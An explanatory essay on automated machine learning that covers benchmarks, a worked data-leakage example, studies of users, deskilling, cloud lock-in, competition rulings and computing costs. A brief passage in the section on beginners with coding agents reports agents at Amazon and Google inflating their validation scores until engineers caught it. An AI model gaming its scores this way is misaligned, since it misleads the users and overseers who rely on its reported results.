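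### What the leaderboard leaves out

Direct contests between people and automated systems are rarer than benchmarks like TabArena, which has no human contestants. Steinhoff's doctoral thesis on work in the AI industry, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), describes a Kaggle hackathon in April 2019 where Google entered an AutoML system against some of the site's top-ranked data scientists. The system came second at predicting manufacturing defects in car parts. In the more recent AgentDS competition, several teams did better than the best AI system working alone. In both contests, the organisers had already chosen what to predict and how to score it.

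TabArena also leaves out much of the difficulty of real projects. Erickson and colleagues accepted only datasets that they could fairly split at random, which excludes tasks that predict the future from past data. They also tested the models on the original tables, without adding features.

Automated systems do less well on harder data. Prior Labs also tested its model on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes predictions about later dates and about new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Ensembles of tuned neural networks still did best on those tasks and on large tables, though Prior Labs' model matched the best alternatives on dates and groups when tables had up to 100,000 rows. The customer-loss dataset from Saif and colleagues is larger than that and involves predicting the future, so it would be one of the harder cases.

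Older comparisons deserve less weight. Only 15 of the 104 datasets in the AutoML Benchmark, an earlier test of automated systems, met TabArena's criteria.

### A column that gives away the answer

The most dangerous errors for a beginner are those that raise the model's score. One such error is data leakage, which happens when a model trains on information that it won't have when someone uses it.

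A shop has records of 10,000 customers, of whom 800 left. One column in its table shows who received a "we miss you" email. The shop sends this email to people who have stopped buying, so 780 of the 800 leavers got it, along with 20 other customers by mistake. The shop uploads the table and asks an AutoML tool to predict who will leave. The tool quickly finds a rule that works, which is to label anyone who got the email as a leaver.

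The shop then applies the model to 10,000 current customers, of whom 800 will leave next month. All 10,000 are still buying, so none has received the email.

| | Past customers | Current customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who received the email | 800 | 0 |
| Leavers the model identifies | 780 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 92% |

The model is useless, but the tool's report would not show this. Holding back test data doesn't help, because the email column is in the test data too. Splitting the customers by date doesn't help either if the shop exported the whole table after the leavers had gone. Automated search makes the problem worse because it ranks models by their validation scores. The models that rely most on the email column rank highest, and a model that had found a real but weaker pattern would rank below them.

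The solution is to check whether the shop would have known each column's value on the day of the prediction. Anyone who works there could answer that for the email column without knowing statistics. But a beginner may not think to ask, especially when the tool has just reported 99.6% accuracy. A tool that shows its code, as Autopilot does, makes the column easy to delete, but only for someone who already suspects it.

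Software can flag a column that alone predicts the answer almost perfectly. A column such as "purchases this year" would be harder to detect if the total includes weeks after the prediction date, because it would raise the score by a believable amount and look like a good feature.

Specialists have trouble with leaks as well. Erickson and colleagues warn that some datasets commonly used in research contain them. They started with 1,053 datasets and could automate only the checks for duplicates and size. They had to do the other checks by hand, including the check for leaks that nobody could undo.

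Even the TabFM-Auto results have mild data leakage. To save money, Fu and colleagues ran the agent's search once per dataset, on the training rows of one split, and then tested the chosen code on many other splits of the same data. Some rows that had guided the search were therefore used as test rows. The effect is probably small, because the agent could use those rows only to choose how to prepare the data. Fu and colleagues also report results for the first split alone, which avoids the problem.

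### Studies of users are mostly studies of specialists

Several teams have studied how people use and view AutoML, but they learned little about beginners. *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* reports interviews with 20 data scientists at IBM, who saw a demonstration and discussed how such tools might change their work. Only five had ever tried one. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed people who had used the tools in their jobs. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, spoke to analysts and managers, eight of whom actively used AutoML or led teams that did. Al Alamin and Uddin (2022), in *Challenges and Barriers of Using Low Code Software for Machine Learning*, analysed questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers.

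| Study | Sample | People without formal training |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* | 20 data scientists | None |
| Xin and colleagues | 16 users | 2 |
| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 29 analysts and managers | 1 |
| Al Alamin and Uddin | About 14,300 posts | Unknown |

Even these small numbers may be too high. Xin and colleagues class two people as novices, but one of them was the chief technology officer of a machine-learning software company and had eight years of experience in the field.

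The other was a manager in supply-chain planning with a year and a half of experience, who was closest to Google's intended customer. This manager said that business units could now use machine learning without hiring teams of consultants. For the technology officer, AutoML improved the company's model by a few percentage points, but development took longer because the officer spent a lot of time exploring the many unfamiliar types of model the tool suggested. Neither account shows whether a beginner's model was any good, since Xin and colleagues recorded people's opinions and did not test their models.

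Specialists interviewed by Crisan and Fiore-Gartland worried about what beginners would do with the tools. One expected users to make "horrific mistakes" without noticing, and another wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Specialists have an obvious interest in saying that their expertise is needed, but the email example is the kind of mistake they describe, and several also saw benefits in letting more people analyse data. One pointed out that many business decisions need only a roughly accurate model.

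The 16 users in *Whither AutoML?* rated the tools an average of 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use but only 2.8 for transparency. This is risky for beginners, who can easily get a model but have little chance of seeing why its score is so high. The users spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand. Some thought better software would take over this work, while others thought it depended too much on knowledge of the business to be automated.

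Al Alamin and Uddin used the forum posts to study where people get stuck, judging difficulty by the share of questions without an accepted answer and by how long the others took to get one. By these measures, the hardest stage was working out what the model should do, followed by deploying and monitoring it. Training was easier, although it prompted the most questions. About a third of the AutoML questions had an accepted answer, compared with about half of all questions on the site. The lower rate may partly reflect how few people know each product. Questions about what a model should do are also hard for strangers to answer because the answers depend on the asker's business.

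These people could also program well enough to use Stack Overflow. Someone who can't code would probably find deployment harder, unless the tool does it for them. Many cloud products do, so deployment may be less of a problem for their customers than it appears on the forum.

*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of sources, with 54 academic papers and 108 informal ones such as company reports and blog posts. It lists 18 benefits and 25 limitations, and concludes that the tools add to human expertise and still need skilled users. The list is based on what people said about AutoML between 2017 and 2022, so a benefit that appears in many blog posts isn't necessarily large.

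*The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) predicts that defining the problem will be the last stage that needs people. That could favour domain experts over data scientists, since a shopkeeper knows better than a statistician what a lost customer costs. But the shopkeeper would still need a way to find out when a model's score is wrong.

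### Beginners with coding agents

Coding agents might provide that help. A beginner can describe the shop's problem in ordinary language, and an agent can ask when the shop sends the "we miss you" email. Agents also read column names, as the wing-noise example shows, so a capable one might flag the email column without being asked.

But an agent instructed to raise a validation score may keep the column, since removing it would lower the score. Agents at Amazon and Google inflated their scores in similar ways, and engineers had to catch it. A beginner working alone with an agent would have no engineer to do that.

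Few trials seem to give beginners such tools and check the models they build. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) describes a user study that comes fairly close. Each participant used both a web page where a language model turned requests in ordinary language into machine-learning code and a programming notebook with AutoGluon already installed. Participants also filled in a survey about their technical background, so the researchers could compare people with different levels of expertise.

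This design mainly tests whether people find it easier to describe a model than to program one. For people who can't code, a no-code product would have been a fairer comparison than the notebook. The study also used AutoGluon 0.7, which is much older than the versions on TabArena's leaderboard.

A more useful trial would give beginners and specialists the same messy records, including at least one leak, and score their models on customers from a later period. It could also give an agent to some of the beginners, chosen at random. The benchmark results show what the tools can do with a well-prepared table, but it would take trials like this to show how often beginners prepare one.

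### Does AutoML deskill data scientists?

If beginners can do more of the work, employers may need fewer specialists, or may pay them less. Steinhoff makes the strongest version of this argument, starting from Taylorism, an early twentieth-century approach to management. Under Taylorism, a manager studies a worker, breaks the job into steps and writes down the best way to do each. Steinhoff calls this codification. Once it is done, the company can give the steps to lower-paid workers or to machines.

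Tuning a neural network seemed safe from automation because not even experts could explain how they did it. One engineer whom Steinhoff interviewed called it a "dark art" and described much of the work as slightly better than random. AutoML tries thousands of configurations and keeps the best, so a company can automate the task without first learning how its experts do it. Steinhoff calls this "automation without codification", and later, in DigiLabour's interview *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry* (2021), "synthetic automation". In that interview, Steinhoff argues that companies are splitting up data scientists' work, passing routine parts to cheaper analysts and automating others, with tools that data scientists themselves are building.

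The idea describes random search quite well, but it leaves out how much human knowledge goes into a search space. Zoph and Le listed the filter sizes their controller could choose, and the designers of many of TabArena's models helped decide which settings to search. These choices codified some of their knowledge, even if nobody wrote down every step of the job.

Foundation models for tables are a better example of what Steinhoff has in mind, because they learn from artificial data rather than records of people at work. Coding agents fit his idea less well because their language models learned from code and text that specialists wrote. The agents therefore depend on a record of expert work, although managers did not collect it by timing workers.

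There is some evidence for the claim that automating AI development threatens jobs. A product manager at a large retailer told Xin and colleagues that data scientists are expensive and often leave, and that AutoML's automatic reports would let a successor see everything a departing colleague had tried. Such reports make individual data scientists easier to replace. A manager at IBM asked why anyone would keep paying data scientists $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps, and expected companies to need fewer of them. One of the programmers Steinhoff interviewed was applying for a doctorate in mathematics, partly in the belief that machines would soon be able to program.

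However, most of the specialists in these studies used AutoML to help with their own work, such as getting a quick baseline, trying unfamiliar types of model, or checking their data. Many of the users Xin and colleagues spoke to also built models by hand to verify the tool's results and correct its errors. Some of Steinhoff's interviewees wanted more automation. One data scientist urged colleagues to automate any routine task, and another was looking for a way to automate feature design.

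A tool that helps specialists can still reduce the number a company needs. Suppose a team of ten data scientists spends a fifth of its time choosing and tuning models. If software did all of that, eight people could do the same work as before, or ten people could do 25% more. The outcome depends on whether the company wants more models once they are cheaper to build. None of these studies measured hiring, pay or the content of jobs over time, so they can't show whether companies need fewer specialists. The interviews also took place before coding agents could do much of the data preparation that specialists expected to keep doing themselves.

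Some of the IBM data scientists worried less about their own jobs than about newcomers, who they feared would apply automated models without learning the underlying mathematics. One pointed out that people learn a lot about their data while building a model by hand. Companies that automate this work may find it harder to train people who would question a score of 99.6%.

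## Do packaged tools make customers dependent on a few cloud companies?

A firm that can't build or check a model itself has to rely on the seller, which is often one of three American companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14% (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, 2026). British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30% and 40% of it (Data Centre Review, *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe*, 2025). These figures cover cloud services in general, so the shares for AutoML products alone may differ.

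Relying on a supplier does no harm while the customer can easily leave. The danger is lock-in, where leaving costs so much that the customer stays. The supplier can then raise its prices or let the service get worse without losing much business.

### Luitse's three sources of power

In *Platform power in AI* (2024), Luitse, a media scholar in Amsterdam, argues that the cloud companies designed their AI services in ways that produce this kind of dependence. To reconstruct what each company had added and how the parts fitted together, Luitse read archived product pages, technical documentation, company blogs and press releases that Amazon, Microsoft and Google published between January 2017 and April 2021. Luitse identified three sources of power.

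Vertical integration means one company owns every layer a customer needs, from the chips to the finished models. Google designed its own chips for neural networks, rented them out through Google Cloud, and adapted TensorFlow, its free software for building networks, to run well on them. In 2019 Amazon released its own chip for running models, and in 2020 it announced one for training them. Customers could use these chips only through Amazon's development tools. By April 2021, Amazon's SageMaker platform had 23 components, covering everything from labelling data to monitoring a finished model. A customer who uses one component has a reason to use others because they work together.

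Complementary innovation happens when other firms use a cloud company's general-purpose parts to build products for their own industries. For example, Google and Amazon both offered language models adapted to medical text, and Amazon sold factories a version of the system that monitors conveyor belts in its own warehouses. Each hospital or factory that builds on such a service gives the cloud company a larger role in that industry.

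Abstraction means hiding a complicated operation behind a simple command. All programming depends on it, but Luitse points out that customers can't change operations that are hidden from them. Microsoft's drag-and-drop tool for building models hid the code behind each block, and customers had to run the finished model on a particular Azure service.

AutoML is Luitse's strongest case of abstraction because it hides nearly the whole job of building a model. Someone using Microsoft's drag-and-drop tool still decides which steps to include, while an AutoML service makes most of those decisions for the customer. Its intended customers are the people least able to notice a bad decision. For example, the shop whose model learned from the "we miss you" email sees only a score of 99.6%.

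### What product pages can prove

Product pages are good evidence of what a company sold and which of its services required others. They don't record how many customers wanted to leave, what leaving would have cost, or what prices customers had negotiated, so they are weak evidence of the effect on customers. Luitse acknowledges that companies write these documents to serve their own interests and may put the real controls in contracts. The documents also can't show whether a company broke competition law.

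Luitse interprets the simpler tools as part of a strategy to gain power. The companies' pages also don't show whether that was the motive, because a company that only wanted to make machine learning easier would have published much the same pages.

The argument about AutoML is also too general. Luitse writes, citing a 2019 paper, that developers could reach Google's AutoML only through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Google now also trains image models that customers can run on their own devices. Luitse's chart of AutoML services covers Google and Microsoft but leaves out Amazon. Amazon's Autopilot automates the work without hiding it, because it writes its pipelines as code that customers can read and edit.

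### The industrialisation of AI

Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024), in *Big AI*, describe a wider "industrialisation" of AI. They mean that AI is moving from research to commercial products in many industries, making those industries dependent on cloud computing and on continued investment in it. They catalogued 852 products and services that the three companies offered in January 2023, of which 86 were in the AI and machine learning category.

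They then counted how often each product's documentation mentioned other products. For Microsoft and Google, the AI platforms were at the centre of the resulting network. The documentation for about 49% of Google's products mentioned AI or machine learning, compared with 37% for Microsoft's and 9% for Amazon's. These counts partly measure how each company writes about its products, so Amazon's low figure doesn't mean it had little AI to sell.

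The paper is more useful on how customers become dependent. All three companies give AI start-ups free cloud credits, technical advice and training. A start-up builds its software with this help, and by the time the credits run out, its code and its employees' skills fit one company's cloud. Free courses and professional certificates have a similar effect on individual programmers.

Investment can tie even a large AI developer to one cloud, though such ties can loosen. When van der Vlist and colleagues wrote, Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, note that OpenAI has since expanded to other clouds.

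*Big AI* doesn't independently confirm Luitse's argument, because it relies on the same kind of company documents. Customers were not asked in either study whether they felt trapped. Judging whether they are trapped requires looking at what they would have to do to leave.

### What makes leaving expensive

Copying data to another cloud is usually easier than rebuilding the processes that use it. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that stores product photographs in the cloud. Each new photograph starts a small program that makes thumbnails and updates the catalogue. If the shop copied only the photographs to another cloud, its website could break. The shop would also have to set up the new storage to start the program, give the program permission to read the files, and ensure that failed jobs run again without publishing incomplete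 listings. Amazon and Microsoft also use different formats for the messages that connect these steps.

Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers egress fees for moving data out. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to waive these fees for customers who were leaving. Hogg and Bulla, who work at an American think tank, argue that this made little difference. To qualify, customers had to leave completely within a short period, but most companies move slowly and take only part of their data.

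Discounts can also discourage a partial move. The large cloud companies run marketplaces for other companies' software and give bigger discounts to customers who buy more through them. A firm that moves one service elsewhere may therefore pay more for the services it keeps with the original supplier. Its employees also have to learn the new supplier's tools, and their skills with the old ones lose some value.

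How much of a model the customer can take depends on the product:

| Product | What the customer can take | What stays with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon on a rented machine | Data, code and model | The machine |
| Amazon's Autopilot | Data, code and models | The connected SageMaker services |
| Google's image models for customers' devices | Photographs, labels and model | The training service |
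| A model available only at an endpoint | Data | The model |
| A fine-tuned Gemini model | Example answers and reward function | The tuned weights |
| A model trained with Tinker | Examples, training program and weights | The training service |

A model trained on tables is often cheap to replace, even if it exists only at an endpoint. The shop still has its customer records and can upload them to another service. At Google's prices, eight hours of training on a table costs about $170. Reconnecting the new model to the shop's voucher system would cost more than training it.

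A fine-tuned language model is harder to replace. The shop can reuse its example replies to tune another company's model, but that model will make different mistakes, so someone has to check its replies again. Google's customers therefore probably depend more on the fine-tuning services it now promotes than they did on the AutoML products these replaced.

A supplier can also force a move by retiring a product, as Google did with AutoML for text and video. The customer then has to pay for the move without getting a lower price. But a customer who has to rebuild anyway has much less reason to stay, because moving to a rival may cost little more than moving to the supplier's replacement.

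### A year's saving against the cost of moving

Suppose a chain of shops pays its cloud company €120,000 a year, and a rival offers the same services for €102,000. Switching would save €18,000 a year. The costs below are invented, except that the first uses an upper limit from a report for the European Commission, cited by Hogg and Bulla. The report found that moving data out costs less than 1% of a year's cloud spending.

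| One-off cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the data | 1% of €120,000 | €1,200 |
| Paying for both clouds for two months | 2/12 × €102,000 | €17,000 |
| Rebuilding and testing the software | 60 working days × €600 | €36,000 |
| Training employees | 10 working days × €600 | €6,000 |
| Total | | €60,200 |

The move pays for itself after:

€60,200 / €18,000 per year ≈ 3.3 years

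If the chain plans three years ahead, it will stay with its present supplier, because switching would cost €60,200 and save only €54,000 in that time. The supplier could charge about €20,000 a year more than the rival (€60,200 divided by three) before leaving became worthwhile. It can charge this premium of nearly 20% without offering a better service.

Abolishing the transfer fee would bring the break-even point forward by only 24 days, and the chain would still stay. Cheaper engineering would make a much bigger difference. If AI agents halved the cost of rebuilding the software, the total cost of moving would fall to €42,200, which the chain would recover in about two years and four months. Amazon and Microsoft both now offer AI tools to help customers move (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). If these tools work well, they could weaken lock-in more than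 any rule about fees.

### Free tools and rival suppliers

Customers can also avoid much of this dependence by using free software. AutoGluon does so well on clean tables that paying for an AutoML service would be hard to justify by accuracy alone. FLAML, which researchers at Microsoft developed, limits the computation a search needs by first trying configurations that run quickly. Katib tunes hyperparameters and searches for architectures on Kubernetes, a free system that runs programs across many machines and works on all the major clouds.

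The cloud companies helped create many of these tools. Amazon created AutoGluon, and Google started Kubeflow, the project that includes Katib. Luitse sees free machine-learning software as another way to draw developers onto the cloud, which is plausible because these companies earn money when people rent processors to run it. But a customer who runs AutoGluon on Amazon's machines can run the same program on another company's. The customer still depends on rented hardware, though one company's processors are much easier to replace than a connected set of services.

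Customers also have more places to rent hardware. Hogg and Bulla describe a wave of "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out computing power for AI, and say that Meta and SpaceX have also entered the business. But they warn that the established companies could use AI models to strengthen their hold, for example by giving their own cloud customers priority access.

There are signs of competition among the three largest cloud companies. Van der Vlist and colleagues cite 2023 market share estimates of 32% for Amazon, 22% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. In Kirkwood's more recent figures, Amazon's share is four points lower and Google's is three points higher, although the two sets of estimates may not use the same method. The combined share has hardly changed, falling from 65% to 63%. New customers can therefore make the large companies compete for their business, but few end up with a provider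 outside the top three.

Free tools are least useful to the firms that depend most on cloud companies. Someone has to install a tool such as AutoGluon, connect it to the company's data and notice when it stops working. A firm with a programmer can manage that, but one without may be unable to build a model at all unless it uses a packaged tool.

Suppose a shop pays $12,000 a year, about the price of keeping a Google endpoint running, for a model that predicts which customers will leave, and the customers it keeps as a result are worth $30,000 a year. The shop is $18,000 better off, even if it can never switch suppliers. But a supplier that knew the shop was trapped could raise the price to almost $30,000 and take nearly all of that gain, so lock-in would mainly change who profits from the model. In practice, the shop could rebuild such a simple model elsewhere, which should keep the price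 well below $30,000.

### What regulators have done

The most direct evidence on switching comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, and the CMA blamed egress fees, incompatible interfaces, delays in sending data between clouds, and a lack of skills. A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, but these obstacles match the costs in the example. The findings concern cloud services as a whole, not AutoML.

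The CMA's final decision in its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for how they treat customers and rivals. In March 2026 the authority instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their services work better with those of rivals, Tech Policy Press reported. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, partly because of concerns that Microsoft's licences restrict competition between clouds, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Kip Meek, who chaired the original cloud investigation, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic.

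By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, Stanciuc reports. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across several clouds. In November it asked developers how they handle permissions, how they use Kubernetes and how easily they can switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). It plans another progress report in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) says it must decide on Microsoft's business software by 13 February 2027. That case also covers whether customers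 can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds, restrict other firms' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the investors sensitive information. The report imposed no rules on the companies, and it covered firms that build foundation models, whose position is very different from that of a shop renting an AutoML service.

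The European Union has gone furthest. From 12 January 2027, its Data Act prohibits cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers, including for transferring their data. According to GeekRadar, the other duties depend on the type of service. A company that rents out basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results elsewhere. For other services, the rules cover open interfaces and the customer's ability to take data along. An AutoML product would normally fall into this second group, so the shop should be able to recover its records. It is much less clear that a right to data would include the weights of a fine-tuned model. The customer still has to pay for its own engineering work, the largest cost in the example.

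On 8 December 2026, the European Commission also named AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under another law, the Digital Markets Act. It found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to switch, and that large investments in AI services reinforce the two companies' position (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover if they don't. Amazon told The Register, a technology news site, that it would appeal.

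The new obligations include letting users move their data continuously and switch between software services on the cloud. But Kirkwood points out that few of the law's other provisions were written with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether those provisions suit cloud services. The decision also does not cover Google Cloud, which has retired the most AutoML products. The Data Act's ban on switching charges does apply to Google, but it would not have kept those products running.

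## Does automation narrow the gap between the largest developers and everyone else?

Even customers who can switch suppliers freely differ in how much skilled staff and computing power they can afford. Automation replaces some skilled work with trial and error run on computers. This helps organisations that lack skilled staff, but it also favours those with the most computing power.

In 2018 Jeff Dean, then head of the research group Google Brain, proposed replacing machine-learning experts with "a lot of computations" and gave neural architecture search as one way to do it. Solving a new problem took data, computation and an expert, and experts were scarce. Dean estimated that about 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data suited to it, according to Hart (2018), in *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*. In a talk to software developers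 in March 2018, Dean suggested that replacing the expert would take about 100 times as much computation.

### What 100 times the computation costs

Whether that is a good deal depends on the size of the model. An Nvidia H100 rents for a median of $3.92 an hour without a long commitment (Sarı, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). An expert paid $200,000 a year, the salary an IBM manager mentioned when discussing AutoML, costs about $770 per working day.

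| Length of one training run | Cost of 100 runs | Expert's time for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU-hour | $392 | Half a day |
| 48 GPU-hours | $18,816 | Five weeks |
| 257 GPU-hours (average in Meta's search campaign) | About $101,000 | Six months |

Trying 100 versions of a small model costs less than a day of an expert's time. For a large model, the expert is cheaper unless the search saves months of work. Most of Dean's 10 million organisations probably need small models, so replacing expert time with computation suits them better than it suits Google.

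Critics doubted that these organisations needed an architecture search at all. Fast Forward Labs (2018), a machine-learning research company, agreed with the teaching organisation fast.ai that the ability to run such a search does not replace expertise. Most people were using transfer learning instead. Fast.ai's co-founder Rachel Thomas also pointed out that Google had a financial interest in the claim that such searches were needed, because it has more computing power than nearly everyone else. Thomas (2019) reports in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* that fast.ai had helped more than 200,000 non-specialists without using any methods from AutoML research. That figure measures how many people fast.ai reached, not the quality of their models.

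The computation that automation requires also fell quickly. The ENAS paper, which Dean co-wrote, introduced a method that cut the computation needed for architecture search by a factor of about 1,000. AutoGluon needs only four hours to train models on a table of data.

### The price of Meta's campaign

Large companies run automated experiments on a far greater scale. Meta's month-long campaign on search suggestions used about 360,000 GPU-hours. Li, Liang and Raj don't name the processor, so these prices assume H100s.

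| Rate | Price per GPU-hour | 360,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lium, a low-cost provider | $1.79 | $0.64 million |
| Median with a reservation | $3.26 | $1.17 million |
| Median on demand | $3.92 | $1.41 million |
| Google's list price, including its management fee | $11.27 | $4.06 million |

An outsider would therefore pay about $1.4 million to repeat the campaign at the median price. Meta probably paid less if it used its own machines.

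Other groups have run much smaller campaigns. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days on post-training, the stage that turns a language model's general abilities into useful behaviour. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had six days to train models. Karpathy's agent ran for two days on one processor.

| Campaign | GPU-hours | Cost of processors |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's program | 48 | $188 |
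| *Athanor* | 3,086 | $10,800 |
| *RSI Arena* | 6,905 | About $27,000 |
| Meta's search suggestions | 360,000 | About $1.4 million |

The *Athanor* figure uses the paper's rate of $3.49 an hour, and the others use the H100 median. A hobbyist could run a two-day experiment for even less on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that rents for 48 cents an hour.

The language models behind the agents add little to these bills. They accounted for 9% of the total in *Athanor*, and the ten agents in *RSI Arena* spent only $1,050 on them, or about 20 cents per job. The agents also spent most of their time waiting. In *Athanor*, an agent was reasoning or using its tools only 9% of the time, while processors were idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of their hours. Faster agents would have saved little time, but more processors would have let the agents run more experiments at once.

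Meta's savings on salaries are harder to estimate. Each engineer at YouTube ran roughly one to ten experiments a week. At that pace, one engineer would have needed between two and 21 years to run Meta's 1,097 candidates, at a cost of $0.4 million to $4.2 million. This probably overstates the saving, because engineers would have chosen fewer and better experiments, and because Meta still needed engineers to design and supervise the campaign.

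Agents remove most of the labour cost of an experiment but none of the processor cost. Dividing Meta's bill by its 1,097 candidates gives about $1,290 of processor time each. At the YouTube rates, an engineer's time would have added between $385 and $3,850 per candidate. Labour would have made up between 23% and 75% of the total, but with agents it makes up very little. When processors are nearly the whole cost, a company with cheap processors has a bigger advantage.

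But the same calculation is much more favourable to small firms. If an experiment takes one GPU-hour, the processor costs about $4 and the engineer at least $385, so labour is 99% of the cost. Agents make that experiment almost 100 times cheaper, while they make Meta's at most about four times cheaper.

The saving in labour does not necessarily reduce Meta's need for expertise. Li, Liang and Raj argue that directing such a campaign takes more knowledge of the field than engineers' old work did. They are describing their own jobs, but the campaign supports their claim because its success depended on a score that engineers had calibrated from past launches. At this scale, computation seems to complement experts more than it replaces them.

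### Why a gain of 0.23% pays for a giant

Meta's campaign increased the number of searches by 0.23%. Suppose a company's income from a product rises by the same percentage for a year. To cover the cost of the campaign, that income has to be at least:

$1.41 million / 0.0023 ≈ $614 million a year

A company that earns $10 billion a year from the product would gain $23 million, while a chain of shops with $5 million in sales would gain $11,500, less than 1% of the campaign's cost. Both estimates are generous because they count all the extra income as profit and ignore the cost of Meta's slower pages. If the true gain was 0.08%, the low end of Meta's margin of error, the break-even income rises to about $1.8 billion.

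The chain of shops has far less data than Meta and would not need 360,000 GPU-hours. It could run a two-day search for $188, and a 0.23% gain would easily pay for that. The difficulty would be finding out whether the gain was real. In a live test, a common rule of thumb for the number of customers needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

Here p is the share of customers who buy something and d is the relative improvement in that share. With this many customers, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of customers buy, detecting a relative gain of 0.23% takes about 27 million customers in each group. A shop with 10,000 customers, split into two groups of 5,000, can reliably detect only relative gains of about 17% or more.

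Meta's search system handles more than a billion requests a day, so Meta can find tiny improvements and add them up. A small firm has to look for large ones, which are easier to find when nobody has worked on the problem before. Going from no model to a decent one is usually worth far more than a 0.23% improvement.

### Who gets computing power cheaply

If agents make experiments easier to run, companies will want to run more. Google expected this in 2022, when *Systems and Machine Learning* (Dean, 2022) called deep learning's demand for computation "insatiable" and listed AutoML among the techniques that multiply it.

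Large buyers pay much less for the same computing power. Data-centre builders earn about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts, according to *Adding It Up* (2026) by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors. A company that can commit for five years pays between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price, but few start-ups or universities could make that commitment. At that discount, Meta's campaign would cost roughly $350,000 to $660,000. These contracts cover whole data centres with various chips, so the discount is only a rough guide to the price of an H100.

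Small buyers also suffer most when processors are scarce. H100s for rent without a long commitment were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. A start-up with money but no contract might have been unable to rent any. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose by 40% as demand for Claude and open-weight models grew sharply.

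The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. But rents for the newest chips were still high in November 2026, when Sarı gives a median of $5.45 an hour, compared with $2.12 in October 2024. Part of that rise may reflect more expensive chips entering the comparison. The median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 over the same period, so people with small models paid less while those who needed the newest hardware paid more.

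### Adapting an existing model

Outsiders need the least computing power of their own when they start from a model someone else has trained. Open-weight models are especially useful because anyone can download, change and run them. In 2023 they were far behind closed models. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combined measure of four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to SemiAnalysis. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5.

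*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the remaining gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

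Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
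| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

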